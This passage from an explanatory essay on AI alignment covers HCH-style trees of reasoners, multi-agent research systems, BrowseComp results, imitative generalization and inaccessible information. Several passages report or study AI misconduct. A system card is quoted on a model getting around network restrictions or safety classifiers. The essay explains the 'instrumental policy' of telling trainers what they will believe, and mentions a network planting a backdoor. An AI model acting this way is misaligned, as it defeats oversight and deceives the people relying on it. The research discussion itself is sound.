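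By 2025, Anthropic had built a multi-agent research system. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's account at length in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead model plans the research and starts three to five sub-agents at once, each of which searches the web separately and sends back a condensed report. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, though it used considerably more tokens. In one task, which was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system succeeded by dividing up the work, while the single agent failed because it ran its searches one at a time.

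That task suits a tree for the same reason counting cures did. One company's board doesn't depend on another's, so the lead can combine the lists without losing anything. Anthropic reported that its system did especially well on questions with several independent lines of inquiry. That is some reason not to expect a similar gain on questions whose parts are closely connected.

The lead's instructions to a sub-agent are much like a question passed down an HCH tree. They give an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task, and the sub-agent starts with a fresh context. But all the reasoners are models, and they aren't copies of one another. The sub-agents are weaker than the lead, and The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents in parallel* describes a separate agent for citations. The lead also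 saves its plan to external memory in case its context overflows.

Some of the early failures came from poor judgement. The lead agent started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, and agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist or distracted each other with updates. They also preferred pages written to rank highly in search engines to academic papers, until human testers noticed and the engineers added advice about good sources to the instructions. HCH would have a person at every node to notice such mistakes, whereas here people noticed them once and wrote the lesson down for every agent.

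*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team of agents that worked without internet access. One lead and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They had a library of formal mathematics, a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. These materials were enough because the proof needed no new observations and the agents could check each step with the proof checker. Earlier attempts at the theorem had failed because agents lost track of the state of the project, so this team used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. That makes it less like HCH, where a copy hears only from its parent and from the copies it consults.

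In other respects, HCH suits current models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. They currently struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The copies in HCH are much closer to tools, because each one answers a single question and then disappears.

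Martin also describes a version of Christiano's advance judgement in use. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Checks like these matter more as trees grow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, the model tried to finish users' tasks by getting around network restrictions or safety classifiers or, more rarely, by accessing a service illegitimately. In a tree of a billion reasoners, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 attempts.

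### How often the searchers find the answer

BrowseComp is the live-web counterpart of BrowseComp-Plus. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. With this many questions, chance could move a score by about one and a half points either way, so the top three are practically tied.

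These are mostly results for single agents, and teams have done slightly better. In Steel.dev's public *BrowseComp* ranking, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 84.3% alone and 88.5% in a team, which removes about a quarter of its errors. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 83.7% alone and 86.6% in a team. Steel.dev also lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, above OpenAI's figure. Steel.dev's figure is probably a team score, since LLM Reference, another site that collects results, has a separate multi-agent entry for the model.

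So a team now adds a few points on this test, whereas Anthropic's 2025 system nearly doubled a single agent's performance on another. The tests differ, but single agents can also now do some of what teams were used for. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding tool, Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search its earlier contexts, so one agent can work through much more material than it can hold at once. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use several agents where one would do better, and describes some who spent months on elaborate designs before trying better instructions for a single agent.

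The tools affect the score too. OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, tested four models with different search providers and different limits on the number of searches. Its best result was 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search engine and up to 25 turns. An estimate of what H can do therefore depends on which search engine H uses as well as who H is.

Leaked material on the live web also distorts the measurement. When Anthropic rechecked the results of its team of Opus 4.6 agents, it found 11 questions that the agents had answered in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The correction lowered the score by about a quarter of a point, so the leaks Anthropic detected explain little of the high scores.

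### Lessons that nobody has written down

The answer to every BrowseComp question is already online. Scores above 90% are strong evidence that reasoners with search can find online facts that no person remembers. Experiments could extend this to facts that nobody has recorded but that someone could observe.

The people labelling dogs by breed would gain less. Search would turn up an identification guide if one exists. Otherwise it would turn up more photographs, and the labellers already had plenty. They could commission thousands more and still not learn how appearance relates to breed.

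They could also train a neural network on the photographs and use it as a tool. Christiano's definition seems to allow this, since it excludes only the model being amplified. A copy would submit a photograph and get back the name of a breed. But nobody in the tree would know how the network reached its answer, and they could catch its mistakes only if they already knew the breeds. The copies would be relying on the kind of unexplained judgement that iterated amplification was meant to let people check.

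Anthropic's research system provides a small example of a better outcome. Willison recounts that the company had an agent try a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrite the tool's description to help later users avoid the problems it had found. Later agents with the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, without repeating the trials. A written guide to the breeds could help the labellers in the same way, if someone could work out what it should say.

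## The view that experience should be condensed into a text people take as given

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed a way to work out what such a guide should contain. A search over many possible texts would pick one that people find plausible and that helps them predict past data. People would then take this text as given when answering new questions. Barnes calls the proposal imitative generalization, because the final model imitates the way people generalize. Christiano hoped it would solve the problem of inaccessible information, meaning what a model has learned but people can neither check nor get the model to report.

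### From past data to new forecasts

Suppose D is a set of past questions x, each with its outcome y, and D\* is a set of questions about the coming years. Ordinary training fits a neural network to D and runs it on D\*. Many networks could fit D about equally well and still disagree about D\*. Which one training produces depends on details such as which is easiest to find, so training has an implicit prior, or starting assumptions about which patterns are likely. Christiano thinks these assumptions are very different from what a person would ideally believe after learning from D.

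He would rather have people extrapolate from past to future. If D and D\* are both small, someone can study D and then forecast D\*. If only D\* is large, people can forecast a random sample of its questions, and a model f can learn to predict what they would forecast for the rest. The problem is harder when D has billions of examples, because nobody can study it. People then need a background text Z of perhaps a few pages, containing methods for extrapolating trends, a few assumptions, and estimates of important quantities.

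For each candidate Z, people make two kinds of judgement. They estimate Prior(Z), the probability that the text is true, without checking it against D. They also take Z as given and estimate the probability of each possible answer to a question. The model f(y|x, Z) learns to predict these second estimates, so that people don't have to make billions of them. The search then looks for the Z that maximizes

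log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z)

where the sum runs over every pair (x, y) in D. For each past question, it uses the probability that a person relying on Z would have given to what actually happened.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) derives this formula from Bayes' rule. If the outcomes are independent given Z, the probability of Z after seeing D is proportional to Prior(Z) times the probability of each outcome given Z. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The best Z is therefore the text that people would find most probable if they could learn from all of D.

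No person has to weigh more than one data point at a time. One person judges whether Z is plausible, another uses it to forecast a single outcome, and addition combines their results, as it did when a parent compared two cure rates using 10,000 patient records. Unlike in that comparison, the search now supplies the hypotheses. It could still miss the household effect, because a forecaster who sees one patient's record can't apply a rule about couples unless the question also includes the partner's record.

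It is somewhat unclear whether Z is a single best guess. Christiano wanted Z to express uncertainty. For example, it could include the claim that each person with a disease infects between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely. Prior(Z) then measures how far Z departs from what people believed beforehand. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that every concrete description of the method so far amounts to finding the single most probable text.

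### Why the model never learns from the outcomes

The outcomes in D affect only the choice of Z and are not a training target for f. If people relying on some Z would have given rain a 30% chance on a day when it did rain, the correct output for f is still 30%.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Christiano's post, objected that a large f might learn facts about the world itself and forecast well whatever Z contained. Christiano replied that f gains nothing from this, because its only task is to predict what a person would conclude from x and Z. A fact people don't already know can improve the score only if it's in Z, where they can find it.

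Another commenter pointed out that f is also a neural network, with the same odd implicit prior as any other. Christiano replied that people can forecast answers to as many randomly chosen questions from D\* as they like, so f never faces a kind of question it hasn't trained on. This ensures good answers only on average. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that f could give catastrophic answers so rarely that probably none would appear during training. Christiano agreed, and said that failures this rare would need a further remedy. But he thought that without something like Z, people wouldn't know which answers to count as failures.

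### The husky on the grass

Barnes explained the method on AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, using the example of the labellers who don't know dog breeds. Every husky in their labelled photographs is on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network trained on the labelled photographs may learn to recognise snow instead of huskies. In imitative generalization, Z is a guide to labelling the photographs, and the search chooses between possible guides.

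Suppose one guide describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other is a rule to label a photograph "husky" if its lower half has a lot of white pixels. The labellers know roughly what animals are, so they find the first guide far more plausible and give it a log prior of, say, −5, compared with −12 for the white-pixel rule. Both guides fit the labelled photographs equally well, with a log likelihood of −20, so the totals are −25 and −32. These are natural logarithms, so the difference of 7 makes the first guide about 1,100 times as probable as the second. Labellers can then use the first guide to recognise a husky on grass.

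The whole margin comes from the prior, so 7 units of better fit would cancel it and more would reverse the result. Suppose people give the true label a probability of 95% when their guide points to it and 5% when it points away. Each photograph that only one of the guides gets right is then worth ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, so just three malamutes on grass would put the white-pixel rule ahead. The sensible guide would lead people to call them huskies, because malamutes, like huskies, look like wolves, while the white-pixel rule would correctly rule them out.

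With thousands of photographs, a silly rule that fits better can win even if people find it implausible, so the search also has to find a sensible guide that fits about as well. For example, a third guide might add that huskies are lighter than malamutes. If people gave it a log prior of −7 and it handled the three malamutes correctly, it would beat the white-pixel rule by 5.

One commenter asked Barnes why developers couldn't just reward a model for accurate predictions and penalize explanations that sound fishy. Barnes replied that nothing would make such explanations match the model's actual reasoning. In imitative generalization, people test a guide by using it, so a guide that sounds good but doesn't help them predict gets a low score. (Whether a text that fits well could hide something harmful is a separate dispute.)

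### Reading the data once

Barnes came to this idea through work on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Suppose one debater wants to solve a physics problem using conservation of energy, the other wants to add up forces, and each claims that its approach has worked better on similar problems. They could settle this by arguing about how well each approach did on each half of the training data, then dividing the data further until they disagreed about a single example. But an efficient model retains a learned preference for an approach without retaining the examples that produced it, so the debaters won't have a record of how the approaches did on each example.

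Imitative generalization goes through the data once, in advance, and records what was learned in the text Z. Later debates and trees of reasoners can cite Z instead of rereading everything for each new question, as the tree in the book experiment had to. Barnes thinks debate alone could answer the same questions only by including, at arbitrary points, arguments as large as the entire training set.

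Christiano acknowledged that forecasts based on a few pages of lessons might be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on D, so he suggested letting Z grow to the size of a library. To answer a question, two models would debate what to predict if everything in the library were true. They would quote short passages, and the judge would never need to read the rest. Amplification could do the same by having copies look up different passages. For comparison, *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a person who can consult Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question. Their answers would be much better than anyone could give from memory, but would still reflect human judgement.

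A library of this kind might run to trillions of words, too many to write down. Christiano proposed a second model, M_z, that would produce any part of it on request. The simplest version would take a number i and return the ith word, but he doubted that this would work. He preferred to have M_z describe a complicated object in terms of slightly simpler ones, and those in terms of simpler ones still, until the pieces were short enough for a person to read. If each object were described in terms of ten others, twelve steps would lead to a trillion pieces, but M_z would only need to take one step at a time. A person following a single line of inquiry would read about a dozen short descriptions.

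### Searching for a good text

Training a neural network is relatively easy because we can use calculus to work out which way to adjust each weight, but we have no comparable method for choosing which word of a text to change. Christiano named this as one of the two main problems with the proposal, since searching for Z would have to be nearly as easy as fitting a network directly to D.

He suggested having people write candidate texts or propose changes to the current one, and training a model to imitate them. The model would turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a text of the kind people might have written. The search could then adjust the numbers instead of the words. If Z were the size of a library, the search would yield a code that nobody could read directly, but M_z could use it to produce any passage someone asked for.

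Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested something similar on a small scale in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They told a language model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then tried to recover the instruction from 10,000 of these continuations by searching for the text that made the same model most likely to produce them. This is the second term of Christiano's formula, with the instruction as Z and an unchanged language model in place of f.

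Seven methods that searched over words more or less directly were each tried 20 times and never named the animal. The researchers' own method first adjusts 128 lists of numbers that the model receives in place of words. It then has the model put these into words, building up the answer sentence by sentence and keeping the versions that fit best. It named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Three of the failed methods found gibberish that fitted the data much better than the model's default instructions did, which illustrates why Christiano's formula also includes a term for plausibility.

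These results are encouraging for searching over numbers first and finding the words afterwards. But the researchers knew that a short text could explain the data, because they had used one to produce it. When they created the preference by altering the model's internal activity, their method was much less reliable. In about a third of those runs, one of the candidate texts named the animal, but the method selected a different text. Hu and colleagues suggest that putting the effect into words loses some of it, because a prompt can express less than a change to the whole network can.

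*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) comes closer to the complete proposal. Its system keeps ten hypotheses in plain English, and a language model uses each one to make predictions. A model then suggests revisions in response to the mistakes. One version usually rejects revisions that fit worse. Another gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit best and replaces weak ones with copies of them. In one task, the system was given 100 labelled sequences of four numbers and had to work out that the label depended on whether their sum was even. The weighted version got every test case right in all three runs. A single hypothesis, with every suggested revision accepted, averaged 87.2%. A simple vote among five such hypotheses averaged only 67.2%, because the wrong rules outvoted the right one.

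However, the system leaves Prior(Z) out of its calculations, because the researchers could sample hypotheses from the language model but couldn't calculate the probability it assigned to each one. Plausibility therefore affects the result only through which hypotheses the model tends to generate. If it generated both the wolf-like dog and the white pixels, and both fitted equally well, the system would not favor the dog. The system also took about 15 times as long as learning a single hypothesis, and the researchers tried it only on small artificial tasks. Both of these experiments had a language model use the texts, so they don't show whether a person could.

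### How probable is a library?

Using a large Z may be easier than judging it. To label one photograph of a dog, a person needs only the passages about similar-looking dogs. But judging Z requires estimating Prior(Z), which depends on the whole text and is zero if any statement in it is certainly false.

People struggle to give sensible probabilities even to simple claims, and one commenter under Barnes's post argued that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes replied that science mostly helps by collecting more data, and that scientists still have to choose among the countless theories that fit the data, which they can't do better than a person with all the help amplification can provide. Such a person could adopt a neural network's implicit prior if they judged it better than their own. People also wouldn't need to put a number on the whole library, because they could compare two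 versions and judge which was more plausible.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), thought there was a deeper difficulty. Suppose four sentences say in slightly different words that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, and each has a 0.9 probability of being true. They are probably all true or all false together, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. Adding the unrelated claim that tomatoes are usually red, also with a probability of 0.9, lowers the probability that all five are true to about 0.8. But one could change the husky sentence little by little until it became the tomato sentence. Each version would nearly repeat the one before it, so there would be no obvious place to start counting a new claim.

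This matters a great deal in a long text. A thousand statements that are each 99% likely have a joint probability of about 0.99 if they are all equivalent, but only about 0.00004 if they are independent. That is a difference of 10 units of log prior, compared with 7 between the two husky guides.

Rohin Shah, who discussed the problem with Irving, thought ordinary debate could handle it. One debater might say that a text has probability 10⁻³⁰, made up of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other might accept the first figure but argue that the second should be 10⁻¹¹. They would then divide the second half in the same way, until they disagreed about a single sentence and a person could decide.

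But even that last decision requires estimating the probability of one sentence given everything else in the library. Shah saw this as a normal debate in which both sides can quote from a large source. Irving replied that neither of them knew what such a debate would look like, and took this as some evidence that no workable version exists or that finding one would take effort. He hoped that people could estimate the probability of the whole library from judgements about small groups of statements.

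*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be true in general. Suppose one claim is that the die shows 1 or 2, another that it shows 1 or 3, and a third that it shows 1 or 4. Any two of these are both true only on a roll of 1, which also makes the third true, so the probability is ¼ for each pair and for all three. If the third claim is instead that the die shows 2 or 3, each pair still has a probability of ¼, but all three can't be true at once. A dishonest debater could therefore cite the correct probabilities for the pairs and draw the wrong conclusion about all three.

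Shah suggested looking at larger groups as the debaters become more capable. Irving thought that an assumption could be slightly false and still safe to use if one left enough margin for error, just as some numerical methods keep rounding errors within a fixed limit no matter who chooses the inputs. Nobody has yet worked out what that margin would be for a library.

### Skills that don't fit into words

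It's probably easier to teach someone to recognise a husky by showing them huskies than by describing one. Barnes accepted this and suggested adding pictures to the guide, which might be enough for dogs, because people are very good at seeing. AlphaFold is a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Barnes said on AXRP that putting everything it has learned into text would be horribly inefficient, and that people would have no idea what the text meant.

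Z could also get a high score if it were just an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. People who followed it would get every past answer right without understanding anything. To prevent this, people would have to give such a text a prior low enough that a text revealing even some of the network's structure would score higher. Barnes thought this might be possible but was confused about how to represent knowledge in a way that allowed it.

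Some experience fits well into words. In *Language and Experience*, Colas and colleagues (2026) studied people and computer models learning ten video games, some of them with written advice from an earlier player. The advice helped both people and models avoid risky moves and make important discoveries sooner. Knowledge could build up over several generations of players, and advice could pass between people and models. But it's easier to write down that jittery squares in a game are deadly than how a husky's face differs from a malamute's.

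Barnes's alternative was to let Z be a neural network with notes attached. The notes might say that one part of the network responds to pointed ears and another to fluffy fur, and that a later part combines them to detect huskies. The search would adjust the network and the notes together to find a combination that people found plausible and could use to make good predictions. Barnes imagined a blind person labelling images. Given only a text, they would have to calculate the edges from individual pixels, which would be close to hopeless. If a network detected ears, tails and fur for them, the job would be manageable, even though they still wouldn't know how it detected an ear.

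Both terms of the formula help to keep the notes accurate. If the part labelled "pointed ears" actually responded to boats, people relying on that label would misidentify dogs, and the fit would be worse. The fit to the old photographs would still be perfect if the part labelled "husky" actually responded to snow, so people would have to notice that this part took its input from a snow detector and ignored the ears and tail, and give the combination a low prior. They could do so only if they checked the part's inputs and the notes on the snow detector were correct.

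Researchers now automate part of this work. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) explains that methods for finding meaningful features in data don't describe those features, so a separate language model writes and scores the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes agents that propose several explanations of a feature inside a language model, refine them and rank them on seven measures. These tools can supply a first draft of the notes. Barnes's test is stricter, because the notes pass only if a person who trusts them can predict as well as the network does.

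### Christiano's later doubts

About a year after his post, Christiano told a commenter that he had largely moved away from the idea of a library much bigger than the network that another model would unpack. A trained network's weights are already a condensed version of D, and Z only has to compete with those weights, so he expected Z to be about the same size. But if Z also has to be as useful and as easy to find as the weights, he thought it would probably have to look a lot like them.

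He worried that this might just restate the original problem. For the time being, he was considering only people with enough time to study all of Z in detail. If the method worked for them, he expected that extending it to people with limited time would be straightforward. The extension would be large, since the largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion weights, and a person reading one every second without a break would need about 5,500 years.

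The same commenter asked whether Z was necessary, since a tree of reasoners could consult D directly. Christiano answered that the tree would still have to decide what to do with D, and to learn at least as much from it as ordinary training does. The advantage of Z therefore depends on its being much smaller than D, so that condensing the data once and using the result many times saves work.

Irving also thought that Z would probably end up being the network's weights, but that the method could still add something. In his example, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A model might recommend stimulus in one conversation and a higher minimum wage in another, and nobody who saw only one would notice the contradiction. A working version of Prior(Z) would have to compare answers across many possible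 conversations and penalize combinations that can't all be true.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if Z has to resemble the weights, the proposal may turn into a form of interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network has learned by examining its insides. It leaves open whether the details of the original scheme are still worth working on. Barnes had already told AXRP in 2021 that no version so far seemed likely to work, but that the direction seemed roughly right and Christiano was vaguely optimistic. The two approaches differ mainly in where they start. Imitative generalization searches for a network that people can understand, while interpretability research tries to make sense of a network that has already been trained.

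## The view that the knowledge should be drawn out of a trained model

A trained network may be the best-informed source that a tree of people could consult. A language model trained on much of what people have written holds more facts than any one person has learned. A person at a leaf of the tree who needs the solubility of salt could ask the model, as the person in Christiano's example did. On this view, the model has already absorbed the data through ordinary training, and the remaining task is to extract what it learned.

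Facts that somebody wrote down are easy enough to draw out of a trained model, and search could supply them too. Unwritten lessons, such as how to tell one breed of dog from another, are harder to draw out if people in the tree want to reason with them as well as apply them. In 2020, Christiano called this kind of knowledge inaccessible information and argued that there may be no way to train a model to state it.

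### What Alice says and what Alice thinks

Suppose a model is trained to predict what Alice will say next. Its trainers can score each prediction against what she then says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking, since her thoughts cause her words. But its training never required it to describe those thoughts, and it may be unable to.

Christiano described two ways information can become accessible. First, people can check a claim directly, using other information they have access to. Second, through transfer, the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also gets some uncheckable ones right. For instance, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might do so by simulating physics, and the same simulation might still work for a month. Christiano found transfer "kind of dicey" and wasn't sure that it covered long-range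 forecasts. Information is inaccessible if people can't reach it by any combination of checking and transfer. His candidates include how much money someone really has, not the figure on their statement, and whether a machine part has hidden damage, not whether the machine will break tomorrow.

Transfer seems especially unlikely for Alice's thoughts. Turning an internal representation into an understandable description takes extra machinery that the model doesn't need to predict her words. The trainers would have to train the model to give these descriptions, but they can't check them against what Alice thought. They can only score the model on questions with known answers and require its other answers to be plausible and consistent.

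A model could meet that standard by translating its representation of Alice into words. It could also work out which answer would score best and give that one, which Christiano called the instrumental policy. Asked whether Alice is happy, a model following this policy gives the answer its trainers will find most believable. When the trainers can check, that answer is the truth, so checking won't expose the policy. When they can't, the policy scores at least as well as honest translation, and sometimes better, because the truth can look slightly wrong to people. Training may also find the instrumental policy more easily, because a model that already understands its trainers only has to predict what they will believe, while honest translation needs extra machinery to turn the model's representations into words.

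To address this problem, Christiano considered a training process that favours policies needing less computation. This might favour honesty, because the instrumental policy has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. One commenter doubted this, because an honest model also has to decide which of many true things to say, and in how much detail. Christiano worried that machine learning seems to benefit from favouring simple models, and that giving this up could make the resulting systems uncompetitive. He also considered having an earlier version of a model check a later one, requiring two models that can't communicate to give consistent accounts, and examining a model's internal workings. He didn't yet see how to turn any of these ideas into a solution.

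To explain why this matters, he imagined a company that makes every decision by running experiments on things it can easily measure. Its code would become unmaintainable and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because it couldn't measure either. People who could judge plans only by accessible facts would make similar mistakes. They need access to one particular fact about a plan, whether it would leave them in a good position, but an AI system with harmful aims could do well if any long-term goal at all were accessible.

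Christiano therefore doubted that amplification could be a complete solution on its own. He thought it narrowed the gaps in speed, size and experience between people and the models they train, but that the tree would probably fail to produce some knowledge, which a model trained to imitate it would also lack. When a reader asked for examples, he mentioned judgements about which technologies are valuable or whether someone is manipulating you, when these depend on internal features of a model that have been validated only by trial and error. Human intuition can be similar, in that someone who can tell which of two towers of cards is more stable may have no argument for it except that they are usually right. Christiano didn't think any other approach handled the problem better, and still considered iterated amplification the best concrete strategy to scale up.

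### A tree that knows whatever a program knows

Christiano had already tried to define what a tree would need to avoid this problem. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he introduced ascription universality. A question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any simple enough computation, whatever beliefs we ascribe to that computation.

People can find out what the tree believes by asking it. A trained network may not answer questions, or may not answer them truthfully, so the definition covers every reasonable way of reading beliefs into it. An observer could watch a chess program's moves, assume that it's trying to win, and infer what it must believe about the position. They could also credit a program with knowing that a number is prime if it outputs 1 for that number and would have output 0 had the number not been prime. An ascription is unreasonable if the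 interpretation itself supplies the knowledge. For example, someone can get the right time from a stopped clock by correcting it with their watch, but the knowledge comes from the watch. Christiano had no precise test for whether an ascription is reasonable and considered this the most informal part of the definition.

Being better informed can't mean being more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact moves some of a person's other estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano defined it through an observer's trust. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the tree's, and 𝔼² for those read into the network. From the observer's point of view, the tree's beliefs dominate the network's if

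𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here Φ is any piece of information about the two sets of beliefs that is simple to define and that, roughly speaking, one could confirm by looking at finitely many of their estimates. The left side is what the observer expects X to be after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer, having learned Φ, expects the tree's estimate of X to be. Dominance requires the two to match whatever the observer learns.

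For example, let X be 1 if the dog in a photograph is a husky and 0 if it isn't. The tree's estimate is 0.9, the network's is 0.2, and the observer learns both. If the tree dominates the network, the observer settles on 0.9. If the network's answer moves them to 0.6, they must think the network contains information about huskies that the tree lacks, so the tree doesn't dominate the network.

No fixed tree could dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore wrote A[C] for a system whose resources grow with the complexity of the computation C, ideally so that it needs only slightly more than C. The family of such systems is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. In the idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, while in the practical version it can also examine C. For HCH, this would mean giving the copies the network's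 training data, along with interpretability tools for relating the network's behaviour to that data. Christiano didn't think any of his practical candidates was likely to be universal without additional mechanisms.

A universal tree would be hard to trick. If a network designed a computer with a backdoor that an attacker could use, a tree that dominated the network would know about the backdoor. The network could still win by luck if it acted on an assumption that was implausible given what the tree knew but turned out to be true.

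But the definition doesn't remove the need for observations. A commenter pointed out that an observer won't defer to the tree about something the observer knows and the tree doesn't, such as a random number the observer has just thought up. If everyone in the tree has forgotten how soluble salt is, the tree can't dominate anything from the point of view of someone who remembers. Universality is a standard for the tree to meet, and it doesn't supply the facts, which in Christiano's examples come from the network's training data.

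### Following a program that works

Christiano considered programs that search for a rule f that correctly answers past questions, then use f to answer new ones. Machine learning does roughly this. He assumed that people in the tree could see the past questions and answers too. How they might acquire the knowledge in f depends on how f works.

Suppose f makes deductions from a set of axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The tree can follow the same deductions, work out how probable the axioms make the recorded hands, and apply Bayes' rule. If people start with odds of 100 to 1 against the claim about Bob, and it makes each of 20 hands twice as probable, the evidence multiplies the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which brings them to about 10,000 to 1 in favour. The people in the tree have never met Bob, but they have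 learned something about his eyes and can draw every conclusion that f draws from it. As in learning the prior, the data determine which hypothesis is favoured, but here the hypothesis comes from a trained program.

Suppose f contains a dynamics model, which predicts how a physical situation will develop. The tree can run the model on past cases and gain confidence in it if the predictions are right. But much of what the model implies may not appear explicitly in its output. Christiano's extreme case is an atom-by-atom simulation of a room containing Alice and Bob. The atoms' positions may determine whether Alice is about to leave, but the output lists only positions, with no reference to Alice.

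To extract facts about Alice, the tree needs what Christiano called a "bridging" hypothesis, which connects the program's variables to familiar ones. For example, the hypothesis might be that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice. The tree can test this by checking whether the cluster passes through the simulated door whenever the records show Alice leaving. If it does, the hypothesis explains facts that the physics alone doesn't. Christiano hoped that finding this hypothesis would not be much harder than finding f. If the simulation can already answer questions about people, it must encode part of the connection.

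A program might also reason in a way nobody would recognise. Christiano imagined one that forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a square grid of numbers. It picks the grid with the largest determinant, a number calculated from the whole grid, among those that satisfy certain constraints, and reads the forecast from one corner. Each row and its matching column stand for some proposition, though nothing in the program identifies which one. The entry where row i meets column j behaves like the probability that propositions i and j are both true. For example, if i and j together imply k, the entry for i and j can't be larger than the entry for i and k.

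The tree could easily learn that the program forecasts well, but learning what the other entries mean and whether to believe them would be much harder. Suppose somebody guesses which proposition belongs to each row. The tree might conclude only that the procedure, read this way, happens to produce good forecasts, or it might conclude that the real world tends to fit grids with large determinants. Christiano hoped that a careful reasoner would prefer the second, bolder claim, because it explains both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts succeed. The reasoner would then have grounds to believe the rest of the grid too.

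He described all this as speculative and had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covered such a case. He was more optimistic about programs that use reasoning to design new methods, because a tree that understood such a program would also understand the reasons to trust the method it designed. He thought the argument seemed weakest for opaque computations that "just work", because the tree may have no evidence for them except their track record, and their success may have no understandable explanation.

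AlphaZero's chess network provides a real example of a bridge. It learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside it. This supports Christiano's hope of finding familiar variables inside an unfamiliar system. But the bridges were easy to check because the researchers tested for concepts that chess players had already named and could recognise on the board.

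### The planets without Newton

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and use the data to train a network that accurately predicts the positions far into the future. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, since they are the most compact way to make such predictions. But nobody can read the laws off its millions of weights. People also can't train it to state the laws, because they don't know them and so can't tell a correct description from one that is only short and plausible.

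Flint concluded that the trouble lies in building AI by search, where people write a test and let training find something that passes it. It would be odd for a chopstick factory to have one department make random shapes and another grade them. Engineers instead design products such as aeroplanes and toothbrushes, and Flint wanted more of AI to be designed, so that people could look inside a system and see whether it was reporting honestly.

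Christiano answered that search was badly outperforming design in AI. He hoped that AI systems might become good enough designers to close the gap, but saw his own job as preparing for the case where search continues to outperform design. Another commenter pointed out that a system people had designed by hand and understood completely would still become harder to understand after it read a book. This applies to any way of giving a system knowledge that its designers lack, so better design would reduce the problem of inaccessible information without removing it.

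One reader also doubted that the network would have learned Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers could predict positions in the sky without them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it had learned to predict orbits by way of gravity, these should have been enough for it to predict the force well. But its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them looked nothing like Newton's and changed with the part of the data they used. The network seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits and little else.

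In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced this failure to the network's design. The original network had treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels and had learned only roughly which labels were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their network numerical coordinates instead, and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of forces, as in Newton's theory.

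A network can therefore predict accurately without containing the law people hope to extract. Small design changes can help, but these researchers already knew which law they wanted, so they could tell when a network had learned it. In Flint's world, people would have several networks that all predicted the planets' motions well, and no obvious reason to prefer the one that represented forces.

### Facts that a model withholds

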